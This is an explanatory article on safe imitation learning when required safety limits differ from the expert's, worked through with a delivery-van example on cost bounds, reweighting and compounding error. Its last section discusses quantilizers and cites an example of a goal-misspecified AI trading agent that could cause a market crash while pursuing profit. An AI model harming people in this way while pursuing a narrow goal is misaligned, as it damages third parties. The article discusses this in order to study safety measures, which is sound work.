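# Safe imitation from one expert dataset when the required safety constraints differ from the expert's

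## What does it mean for the required constraints to differ from the expert's?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who already performs it. Developers use it where a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to score. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example and lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight and games among the other uses. The recordings show what the demonstrator did, usually without a score, and the program has to perform about as well. The literature calls the demonstrator the expert, though the paper stresses that the expert need not be optimal.

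Safe imitation learning also requires the program to keep to certain limits while it works, and usually assumes that the expert kept to them too. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), for instance, the learner never gets a cost signal for breaking a rule and becomes safe by matching an expert who obeyed the rules. This is reasonable as long as the rules stay the same. Cheng, Shen and colleagues warned in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset* (2023) that such methods may fail in applications with different safety constraints, and set out to learn safe policies for a variety of prescribed constraints from one set of recordings.

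For example, a delivery driver who travels repeatedly from a depot to a shop takes the school street on 80% of trips, the ring road on 20%, and the river road never. The city now wants fewer vans outside the school, so it assigns a cost of 1 to each trip past the school and 0 to any other trip, and requires an average cost of at most 0.4 per trip. The driver's average is 0.8, so a faithful copy of the driver would incur twice the allowed average cost.

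### Policies, occupancy and expected cost

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, where a state is the situation in which the agent chooses. The driver's policy at the depot is 0.8 for the school street, 0.2 for the ring road and 0 for the river road. Its support, the set of behaviours with probability above zero, contains the first two roads but not the river road. The expert dataset records one demonstrator's states and actions, without reward labels unless stated. The dynamics determine how each action changes the state of the environment, including the agent's own body. They hardly matter for the van, which returns to the depot whichever route it took, but they matter a lot for a walking robot, because one bad step changes every state that follows.

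Tasks with many steps need a way to add up costs over time. A common way is to use a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and give a cost t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps ahead counts about 0.35 times as much as a cost now. All the weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the normalised form, which sums to one over an unlimited horizon:

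ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

A cost function c(s, a) scores how unsafe each pair is. The expected cost of a policy π is then a weighted sum over all pairs:

C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) · c(s, a)

For the driver, this gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0.8. Many papers leave out the factor 1 − γ and use discounted totals, which express the same constraint in different units. With γ = 0.9, the driver's cost is then 8 and the city's limit is 4.

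The occupancy measure is useful because it lets us answer questions about long sequences of behaviour using a single table of numbers. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy (Ho and Ermon, 2016, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*), and dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers that policy. Expected cost is linear in ρ, so averaging two occupancy measures averages their costs. Expected cost is generally not linear in the action probabilities, because changing them in one state can change how often the agent reaches other states.

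### Putting a price on cost

A constraint consists of a cost function and a cost limit, which is the largest expected cost a policy may incur and still count as safe. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an agent maximises reward subject to one or more constraints. When there is no reward to maximise, as can happen in imitation, the agent maximises closeness to the expert instead.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on cost. With R(π) for expected reward, d for the limit and λ ≥ 0 for the price, the learner maximises

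R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

so that each step in effect earns r − λc instead of r. The price λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how λ grows when the policy exceeds its cost budget, which strengthens the penalty on unsafe behaviour. When the policy is under budget the price falls, though never below zero.

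Suppose a trip is worth 10 by the school street, 7 by the ring road and 5 by the river road, and at most 40% of trips may use the school street. The learner enforces this limit by subtracting a penalty from the value of each school-street trip. The school street is the best choice when the penalty is below 3, and the ring road is best when it is above 3. At exactly 3 the two are equally good, and taking the school street on 40% of trips and the ring road on the rest meets the limit with an average reward of 8.2. A learner that always picks the best road at the current penalty will therefore switch between the two as the penalty crosses 3. If the penalty changes in proportion to how far the learner is above or below the limit, the learner will take the school street in 40% of rounds over the long run, but no single round's policy will be the right mixture.

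The penalty also jumps in this way during real training. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for a fixed policy, the ideal penalty is zero while mean cost stays within the limit and switches on only after a violation. It can therefore lag behind a changing policy when cost estimates arrive late. The underlying theory is sound. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that, for a general class of policies, solving the problem with a penalty gives the same result as solving the constrained one, and that this holds approximately for sufficiently rich parametrised policies such as large neural networks. The proof does not guarantee that a training run will find the solution.

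### Three ways to learn from an expert

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, training a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It is an offline method, so the learner never practises in the environment. A small mistake can therefore carry the learner into a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples and makes further mistakes. In the classical analysis, the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues showed that the growth is only linear for a deterministic expert if the learner uses the logarithmic loss and one set of parameters for all time steps. However, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure.

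Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the learner practises in the environment until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. The classifier, or discriminator, receives state-action pairs from both and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher for pairs that look like the learner's. The learner then updates its policy using −log D as the reward, which is higher for expert-like pairs, and the cycle repeats. In effect, this reduces a statistical distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL needed few demonstrations and almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, but it needed a lot of practice, about as much as it had taken to train the expert from true rewards.

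Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that the expert's behaviour maximises, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for that reward. Many such algorithms are slow because they have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they revise the estimated reward. Several different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. However, the method yields an explicit reward, which a developer can in principle reuse under other constraints. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL does not recover the reward function. A related technique, constraint inference, looks for the constraints that the expert's behaviour obeys.

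### How a new constraint can differ

A new constraint is one required at deployment that the expert did not necessarily obey. The simplest case is a tighter limit on the same cost, as with the city's 0.4. Changing conditions can also require a tighter limit, even without a new law. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a highway, where a gap that is safe in slow traffic and good weather is too small at high speed in bad weather.

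The required limit may also be looser than the expert's. With the illustrative rewards above, a driver who maximised reward under a limit of 0.8 would produce exactly the recorded split of 80 to 20. If the city then relaxed the limit to 0.9, a copy of the driver's policy would still be safe but would earn 9.4 on average, while the best policy would use the school street on 90% of trips and earn 9.7.

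When the cost function differs, it is harder to predict whether the expert satisfies the constraint. Suppose residents of the ring road get a cost of 1 imposed on each trip along it, with a limit of 0.1. The driver had no reason to consider this cost and incurs 0.2, which is above the limit. With a limit of 0.3, the driver would have complied by luck.

Finally, the expert's own constraint may no longer apply. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) includes a cartoon in which the expert takes a longer route over an upper bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. If the lion leaves, an imitator will still take the longer route. Copying the expert is then safe but wasteful, as it is when the required limit is looser than the expert's.

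A copy of the expert is therefore safe if the cost the expert actually incurs under the new cost function is within the new limit. Comparing the new limit with the expert's old one can give the wrong answer. For example, a driver who was allowed 0.9 but averaged 0.8 already satisfies a new limit of 0.85, even though the rule has become stricter. The trip records show the 0.8 average but not whether the driver had any limit.

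### Limits on average and rules without exceptions

A limit on expected cost allows violations if they are rare enough on average. A van that makes one trip a day and passes the school with probability 0.4 complies with the city's rule, but it has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of passing the school at least once in a five-day week. If no van should ever pass the school, an expected-cost limit of 0.4 is the wrong kind of constraint.

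*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes limits on expected cumulative cost, limits on the probability of any violation during an episode, and rules that must hold with probability 1, either for the episode's total cost or at every step. The practical difference can be large. In a toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the agent can either stop or repeat an action that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Under a probability-one limit of five, the best policy does exactly five units of damage every time. Under an expected limit of five, the optimal policy the paper considers repeats the action with probability 5/6 at each turn, so about a third of episodes end with more than five units.

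A strict enough limit on the expected number of violations also limits the probability of any violation. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number, so holding the van to 0.05 expected school trips a week guarantees a weekly chance of at most 5%. Limiting the chance to 5% does not keep the expected number to 0.05, because a van that passes the school on all five days in 4% of weeks meets the 5% limit but averages 0.2 school trips a week. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a suitably chosen limit on expected cost is enough to guarantee a limit on the probability of violation, though the two limits are not equivalent.

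If costs are never negative, an expected-cost limit of zero is a hard rule, because any chance of a violation makes the average positive. Anwar and colleagues define their constraints this way. In training, though, they allow a very small positive limit, because their learned cost is never exactly zero and no policy could meet a strict limit. The single penalty weight described above, or Lagrange multiplier, is also poorly suited to rules that apply in each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses replacing it with a neural network that sets a separate multiplier for each state, and finds that this amplifies the oscillations in training.

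A hard rule, one that allows no exceptions, is difficult to meet in practice even when the developer can state it exactly. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) alternates ordinary imitation steps with steps that pull the policy's actions towards the safe set. The resulting controller runs without a safety layer, a component that replaces a policy's unsafe actions with safe ones. In simulated racing, it matched the lap time of unconstrained imitation and cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1%, which would still break a hard rule.

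### What the learner knows

Methods that sound alike often solve different problems because they start from different information. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) compares its set-up with two earlier ones, including that of Anwar and colleagues, which it cites as Malik et al. (2021).

| Formulation | Reward | Cost function | Cost limit | Practice in the environment |
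|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Known | Unknown, inferred from the expert | Known (zero) | Yes, in a simulator |
| Cheng and colleagues | Unknown | Known | Known | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues | Unknown | Known | Unknown, estimated from the expert's average cost | Yes |

Only Cheng and colleagues' formulation lets the developer set a limit that the expert did not meet. Anwar and colleagues assume that the expert obeyed the constraint they are looking for. Shao and colleagues can measure cost with sensors, such as a battery gauge, but have no safe range for the readings, so they require the learner's average cost to be no higher than the expert's. For the delivery records, that requirement would set the limit at 0.8, which the driver's habits already meet. The city's problem belongs in the middle row because the cost and the limit of 0.4 are known, but the driver's reasons for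 preferring one road to another are not given. Plain behaviour cloning would have none of the four, since it receives only the trip records.

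## Why does copying an expert also copy its violations?

A policy's expected cost depends only on how it divides its time among state-action pairs. Two policies that divide their time in nearly the same way therefore incur nearly the same cost, whatever the cost function is. This helps when the expert satisfies the new constraint, but if the expert violates it, any sufficiently close copy will violate it too.

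### The central inequality

Total variation distance measures how far apart two occupancy measures are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TV(ρ, ρ_E) = ½ Σ |ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)|

Here ρ belongs to the learner and ρ_E to the expert. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of time one would have to move between pairs to turn one occupancy measure into the other. Now let every pair cost between 0 and c_max. The difference in expected cost is

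C(π) − C(π_E) = Σ [ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)] · c(s, a)

Both occupancy measures sum to one, so the positive differences add up to TV and the negative ones to −TV. The learner's extra cost is largest when every pair it visits more often than the expert costs c_max and every pair it visits less often costs nothing. The reverse case gives the largest saving, so

|C(π) − C(π_E)| ≤ c_max · TV(ρ, ρ_E)

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves the same result for rewards. Its factor is 2R_max/(1 − γ) because the rewards range from −R_max to R_max and the totals are discounted.

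If the expert's cost is below the limit d, any learner within a distance of (d − C(π_E))/c_max is safe. If the expert's cost is above the limit, every safe policy satisfies

TV(ρ, ρ_E) ≥ (C(π_E) − d) / c_max

Neither statement depends on how the learner was trained or on how much data it had.

### How far a safe policy must depart from the expert

The delivery driver's average cost is 0.8, the city's limit is 0.4 and c_max is 1, so a safe policy must be at least 0.4 away from the driver's. Taking the school street on 40% of trips and the ring road on 60% is exactly 0.4 away and just meets the limit. So is a policy that keeps the ring road at 20% and sends the other 40% of trips along the river road, which the driver never used. The inequality gives no reason to prefer one to the other. (Whether a learner can get by with reweighting what the expert already does is a separate question, taken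 up in the next section.)

Moving far enough from the expert does not guarantee that a policy is safe, either. A van that takes the school street on 60% of trips and the river road on 40% is also 0.4 away from the driver, but it still breaks the limit.

The minimum departure can be larger than the formula gives. Suppose the ring road and the river road both pass a nursery, and each trip along them costs 0.25. The driver's cost is then 0.85, and the formula gives a minimum departure of 0.45. But moving a trip off the school street now reduces its cost by only 0.75, so the van has to move 60% of its trips to bring its cost down to 0.4.

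In tasks with many steps, the dynamics restrict the choice further, because an agent must reach a state before it can spend time there. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes the safe set exactly for finite problems as the occupancy measures that meet the cost limits and satisfy linear flow equations, which encode the dynamics. If this set is empty, no policy is safe. Otherwise, the minimum departure from the expert is the distance from the expert's occupancy measure to the set.

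There is also a simple upper bound. Take any policy whose cost C₀ is below the limit, follow it in some episodes and follow the expert in the rest. The share of episodes needed to reach the limit is

(C(π_E) − d) / (C(π_E) − C₀)

and the mixture cannot be further from the expert than this share. In the nursery example, always taking the ring road costs 0.25, so the upper bound is 0.75. The true answer, 0.6, lies between this and 0.45. A developer who knows one safe policy and the expert's average cost can therefore bracket the necessary departure without solving the whole problem.

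### Imitation error and constraint mismatch

A learner can exceed the limit for two reasons, which the following identity separates:

C(π) − d = [C(π) − C(π_E)] + [C(π_E) − d]

The first bracket is imitation error, the extra cost the learner incurs because it does not behave exactly like the expert. The second is constraint mismatch, the amount by which the expert's cost exceeds the new limit. The second bracket does not depend on the learner, so more demonstrations from the same expert can reduce only the first.

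Suppose a learner counts the driver's trips and copies the observed shares. With a limit of 0.85, which the driver meets, a copy made from 25 recorded trips has a 23% chance of breaking the limit because the sample may contain too many school trips. With 2,500 trips, that chance is negligible. With the city's limit of 0.4, which the driver exceeds, a copy made from five trips has about a 6% chance of being safe by luck, and that chance shrinks toward zero as more trips are recorded.

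GAIL has the same difficulty, since a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure is unsafe under a mismatched constraint.

### How small mistakes compound

Imitation error can be large even when the learner predicts the expert's actions well. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classical analysis in 2010. Suppose a cloned policy errs in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits and never recovers after its first mistake. A mistake at step t then spoils the rest of a task of H steps. Summing over every step at which the first mistake could happen gives an average of about εH²/2 spoiled steps. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a task of 100 steps has half a spoiled step on average, but a task of 1,000 steps has about 48.

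One remedy, used by the DAgger algorithm (Ross et al., 2011), is to let the learner act and then ask the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives DAgger's error as proportional to uεH, where H is the length of the task and u limits how much a single mistake can worsen the expert's later performance. If the expert can recover from a mistake with little loss in performance, the error grows linearly with H. DAgger requires an expert who is still available, which a fixed dataset does not provide.

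With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the task's length. Xu and colleagues proved that the distance between the occupancy measures is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the states the expert visits. In one of their examples, which reaches this bound, an expert at a fork takes the first path with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, then stays on that path forever. The clone's probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15. With γ = 0.99, the fork accounts for 1% of the expert's discounted time, so the average disagreement is 0.0005, but the occupancy measures are 0.05 apart. If the second path has a safety cost of 1 per step, the clone's discounted average cost is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the expert.

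Xu and colleagues' bound on the lost value grows linearly with 1/(1 − γ) for GAIL and quadratically for behaviour cloning. GAIL's advantage depends on training reducing the distance between the imitator's and the expert's state-action distributions, and they do not conclude that GAIL is better overall.

### What recent theory has changed

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound is tight for a learner that minimises the number of wrong actions. Foster and colleagues reached their linear bound for the logarithmic loss by considering whole episodes. They look at the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in an episode. Until the first disagreement the two are in the same states, so this probability is the same whether one follows the expert's episodes or the learner's. A learner that rarely disagrees on the recorded episodes will therefore rarely go astray in its own. For a deterministic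 expert, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is expected total reward, R is the most reward an episode can bring, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. Since the reward can be any bounded payoff, the bound also limits how far the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's, with R as the largest total cost of an episode. Suppose an episode costs 1 if anything goes wrong and 0 otherwise. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner's failure rate is at most 1.4 percentage points above the expert's, however long the episode is.

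This holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates and the set of candidates does not grow with the length of the task, which usually means using the same parameters at every step. An expert who randomises, as the delivery driver does, is harder to copy, because in the worst case the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations.

The first assumption often fails. For instance, a human driver may react to things that a robot's camera does not show, and then no policy based on the camera can reproduce the driver's behaviour. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that in such cases the error of behaviour cloning can again grow with the length of the task, even if one of the candidates is a good approximation. They describe an estimator that avoids this growth in principle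 but is impractical to compute. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has an error factor of order H in the worst case. In experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), behaviour cloning likewise deteriorated strongly with length when the learner could not see everything the expert saw, whereas Foster and colleagues had found little deterioration in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert.

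### Continuous actions

Continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, create a different difficulty. A learner can get very close to the expert's angle but will almost never match it exactly, so the probability of disagreeing somewhere in an episode is 1 and a bound based on it is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that errors can in fact grow exponentially with episode length. They constructed a family of problems in which the error during an execution of H steps is at least of order 1.05^H times the achievable error on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

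Imitation can fail in these problems even though the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out exponentially quickly both without control and under the expert's control. The learner does not know the dynamics, and the data are consistent with two possible systems. Imitating the expert well enough for one destabilises the other. In simulations, applying no control or random control eventually did better than every learned policy.

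For safety, the most telling part is that the expert's cost in these problems is zero with probability 1, while the imitator incurs a positive cost with a probability that does not shrink as the data grow, although the size of that cost can. Imitation error can thus break a rule that the expert never broke. (Shao and colleagues also report that leading imitation methods copy cost-constrained behaviour poorly.)

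The result covers any algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, if the policy it produces is smooth, has no memory and adds at most the same random noise in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the dynamics may be unstable, every algorithm that learns only from this data can fail, whatever kind of policy it produces. These are worst-case results, however. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with length on a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert stabilises the system and its recorded trajectories are sufficiently spread out.

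*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that two practical methods get round the obstacle, each under its own condition. If the system is stable when left alone, the learner can predict several actions at once and carry them out without checking the state in between (action chunking). If the system is stable only under the expert's control, the developer can add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data show how the expert corrects small deviations. The second method changes the dataset, so it cannot help someone who has to work with existing recordings.

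Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give a simpler explanation of why chunking helps. In their model, a deviation in the state carries over to the next state and also shifts the learner's action by up to the same amount, so it can double at every step. A policy that acts on an observation from several steps earlier uses a state with less accumulated error. They prove the same upper bound on compounding error for these delayed policies as for chunked ones. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, predicting one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, chunking in 89.2% and a delayed policy in 94.0%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, chunking did much better than delay (75.2% against 51.6%), which they attribute to chunked policies behaving like an average of many predictors. These success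 rates don't measure safety, since a robot can break a safety rule and still complete its task.

### When the violations are slips

Some violations are accidents, as when a careful driver occasionally misses a turning. A developer would like to learn the policy the driver meant to follow. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who, at each step, follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise acts from a noise distribution. Ordinary behaviour cloning converges to the noisy expert's policy, so it copies the accidents too.

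If the developer knows the expert's slip rate η and the noise distribution, the learner can fit a clean policy whose noisy version matches the data. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of demonstrations needed for a task of H steps by (1 − η)^−(H+2). If the expert slips in 5% of steps, the multiplier is about 190 for a task of 100 steps and 32,000 for one of 200. If the learner can instead query the noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the amount of expert data needed grows only polynomially with task length. In an experiment on adding 31 numbers step by step, the expert started to go wrong with probability 0.2 at each step. Behaviour cloning learned nothing even after more than a million expert interactions, while Sriraman and colleagues' interactive method reached perfect accuracy.

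When the noise is unknown, several clean policies may fit the same data. Sriraman and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic and that slips are rare enough for its intended action to be identified. The delivery records satisfy these assumptions if the driver's true policy is to take the school street and the ring road trips are slips. Removing those slips would then send every van past the school and raise the average cost from 0.8 to 1.

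## When does the expert's own data already contain acceptable behaviour?

The simplest way to meet a new constraint is to keep the expert's behaviour and change only how often each part of it occurs. The learner then needs no reward function or new skills, because it only does things the expert has already done. This can work if the expert met the new constraint some of the time, as the delivery driver did by taking the ring road on 20% of trips.

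Total variation distance, which gave the minimum departure from the expert, does not distinguish a trip moved to the ring road from one moved to the unused river road. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does. For a new distribution q over trajectories (complete runs of the task, here single trips) and the expert's distribution P, it is

KL(q‖P) = Σ q(τ) log [q(τ) / P(τ)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if q gives any probability to a trajectory outside the expert's support. It is therefore finite if 40% of trips move to the ring road, but infinite if they move to the river road.

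### Keeping only the acceptable trajectories

For a rule without exceptions, let p be the probability that one of the expert's trajectories obeys it. The developer discards the other trajectories and divides the remaining probabilities by p:

q(τ) = P(τ)/p if τ is acceptable, and 0 otherwise

Conditioning the expert's trajectory distribution P on obeying the rule gives q. If the expert obeys the rule with probability p, the ratio q/P is 1/p for every trajectory that remains, so KL(q‖P) = log(1/p). No distribution that obeys the rule is closer to P, because any such distribution r satisfies KL(r‖P) = KL(r‖q) + log(1/p), and KL(r‖q) is never negative. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) reaches the same result for language models. For example, if every text must be about sport, the closest distribution is the original model's distribution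 conditioned on the text being about sport.

The ratio 1/p also limits side effects. Let g be any other non-negative cost, including one that nobody has thought to measure. Conditioning multiplies the probability of each trajectory by at most 1/p, so

E_q[g] ≤ E_P[g] / p

If the city bans the school street, p is 0.2 and every trip takes the ring road. The divergence is log 5, about 1.61 nats, and any other cost can rise at most fivefold. Disturbance to ring road residents rises by the full factor of five, since the van now passes them on every trip. If the driver had a minor collision on one trip in 1,000 before the ban, the new rate could be anything from zero to one in 200, depending on where the collisions happen.

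Compliance over a whole episode can be much rarer than compliance at each step. If an episode is a five-day week with one trip a day, the driver avoids the school all week with probability 0.2⁵, or once in 3,125 weeks, so 100 recorded weeks will probably contain no acceptable week. They will still contain about 100 trips by the ring road, and the developer can condition on single trips because the van returns to the depot each time. A walking robot's recordings are harder to divide this way because the end of one acceptable fragment may not match the start of another.

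### Meeting a limit on average cost

Under a limit on expected cost, the learner can keep part of the unacceptable behaviour. The closest distribution minimises KL(q‖P) subject to Σ q(τ) c(τ) ≤ d and Σ q(τ) = 1, where c(τ) is the cost of a whole trajectory. With a multiplier λ for the limit and μ for the total probability, setting the derivative with respect to q(τ) to zero gives

log [q(τ)/P(τ)] + 1 + λc(τ) + μ = 0

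and therefore

q(τ) = P(τ) e^(−λc(τ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the expert already meets the limit, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise λ takes the value at which the average cost equals d. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through the same steps for a learner that maximises reward minus β times its KL divergence from a base policy. With negative cost as the reward, the two problems have the same solution when λ = 1/β.

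A zero derivative does not by itself prove that this is the minimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof without calculus. In the notation used here, every distribution r whose divergence from P is finite satisfies

KL(r‖P) = KL(r‖q) + KL(q‖P) + λ(d − E_r[c])

If r meets the limit, the last term cannot be negative, so r is at least as far from the expert as q is.

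Before normalisation, the reweighting multiplies the driver's 0.8 probability of taking the school street by e^(−λ) and leaves the ring road's 0.2 unchanged. The school street's share falls to 0.4 when e^(−λ) = 1/6, so λ = log 6, or about 1.79. The divergence is 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 nats. Z is 1/3, so no route becomes more than three times as common as before, and no other cost can more than triple.

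The driver's share for each road changes smoothly as λ rises, without the jump from one road to the other described earlier. As the limit approaches zero, λ grows without bound and the reweighting becomes plain conditioning.

Khalifa and colleagues estimate λ from samples. They weight each sample by the exponential factor, compute the weighted average and adjust λ until the average matches the target. A developer can do the same with recordings. If 80 of 100 recorded trips pass the school, each of those 80 gets a weight of 1/6 and the other 20 keep a weight of 1. Discarding five in six of the school trips at random has the same effect on average, but leaves only about 33 recordings. Weighting retains more of the data, since the weighted set is equivalent to 50 equally weighted trips by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

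| Requirement | School street / ring road | Divergence from the driver | Largest possible rise in another cost | Trips left from 100 if the rest are discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 20% | 0 | None | 100 |
| Average cost at most 0.4 | 40% / 60% | 0.38 nats | 3 times | About 33 |
| No school street | 0% / 100% | 1.61 nats | 5 times | About 20 |
| Neither road | Impossible | Infinite | No bound | 0 |

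### When the expert never complied

If the city also bans the ring road, p is zero and no trips remain to reweight. The river road may be acceptable, but the records contain no trips along it. Reweighting also can't bring the average cost below the lowest cost in the expert's support. If each ring road trip has a cost of 0.25, as in the nursery example, reweighting can't meet an average limit of 0.2.

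Acceptable behaviour can also be in the expert's support but missing from the dataset. If the driver complies on 1% of trips, a dataset of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing no acceptable trip. The developer needs about 300 trips for a 95% chance of at least one.

A trained model of the expert can help here because it can generate new samples. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) fine-tuned generative models towards the distribution closest to the original that had a required average. In a simulation, they accurately raised the share of one class of outputs to 80%, even when it made up only one in 1,000 of the original model's samples. However, the original model in that test exactly matched the distribution it was meant to represent. A model trained on 100 trips could generate any number of new ones without adding evidence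 about how the driver behaves on rare occasions.

Fine-tuning can do more than reweight a model's existing outputs. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned an image model that drew too many lions and too few foxes and wolves. The proportions became much more even, but about 8% of the new images showed animals from outside the wildlife class, and some blended several animals. For an imitator, the equivalent would be a movement that the expert never made.

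### Chance outcomes cannot be copied

So far, whether a trip is acceptable has depended only on the driver's choice of road. Now suppose the city bans passing the school only when children are outside. Children are outside on half of the school-street trips, and the driver can't tell in advance. The acceptable trips are then the 40% that pass an empty street and the 20% that use the ring road. Conditioning on them gives a distribution in which two-thirds of trips take the school street and none breaks the rule. But a van that takes the school street two-thirds of the time will still break the rule on a third of its trips, because children will be outside on half of its school-street trips.

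A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Conditioning changes both, but the learner controls only the first. The only route policy that obeys the safety rule always takes the ring road. It diverges from the expert by 1.61 nats, rather than the 0.51 nats, or log(1/0.6), obtained by conditioning.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling game in which methods that imitate high-scoring trajectories fail even with infinite data. Grouping the trajectories and conditioning on each group's average return may not solve this. According to *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), the groups can still contain information about chance events that the policy cannot reproduce.

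*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses what happens when a learner copies the actions from successful trajectories. If success means obeying the rule, copying these actions exactly never makes violations more frequent. In deterministic environments, the distribution of states is the same with and without the luck that successful trajectories can involve. In random environments, the method's weakness is that it may hardly change the policy. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the original policy chooses between them equally. Copying the successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, although always choosing the better action would give 0.505. In the school example, compliance rises from 60% to 67%.

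Average limits have the same problem. The remedy is to reweight by expected costs instead of the costs incurred on each recorded trip. Suppose each school-street trip now has an expected cost of 0.5 and the limit is 0.2. If the learner reweights recorded trips by their incurred costs, it will take the school street on 73% of trips and incur an average cost of 0.37. Reweighting the two roads by their expected costs reduces that share to 40%, which meets the limit. In a longer task, the learner has to estimate the expected future cost of each action in each state, which requires practice, a model of the dynamics or enough recordings to compare the outcomes.

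### Staying near a demonstrator as a safety measure

The 1/p bound also appears in an argument about AI systems whose goals are badly specified. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which choose a random action from the top share q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might describe how likely a human is to take each action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's research institute, MIRI, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, whose goal does not take into account whether it causes a crash. If people seldom take actions that cause crashes, an agent that picks from the best 10% of human actions will seldom do so either.

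A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1. As with conditioning, this is because selecting the top share multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q. Taylor showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of cost bound, but also found that they behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the factors multiply across repeated choices. Choosing separately with q = 0.1 on each of five days can make a particular week's sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead applies a variant of the idea to the choice of a whole policy.

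The bound is much less useful when the demonstrator breaks the required rule. The driver's average cost is 0.8, so the bound is 8 for q = 0.1, and even for q = 1 it is above the city's limit of 0.4. A quantilizer that ranks trips by the rewards used earlier (10, 7 and 5) would choose the school street every time and raise the cost to 1. If it ranks trips by the city's cost instead, q = 1/3 gives the 40:60 mixture derived above, and q = 0.2 gives the ring road alone. The developer therefore has to put the known rule into the ranking. Imitating the driver can then protect only against other harms, and only to the extent that the driver avoided them.

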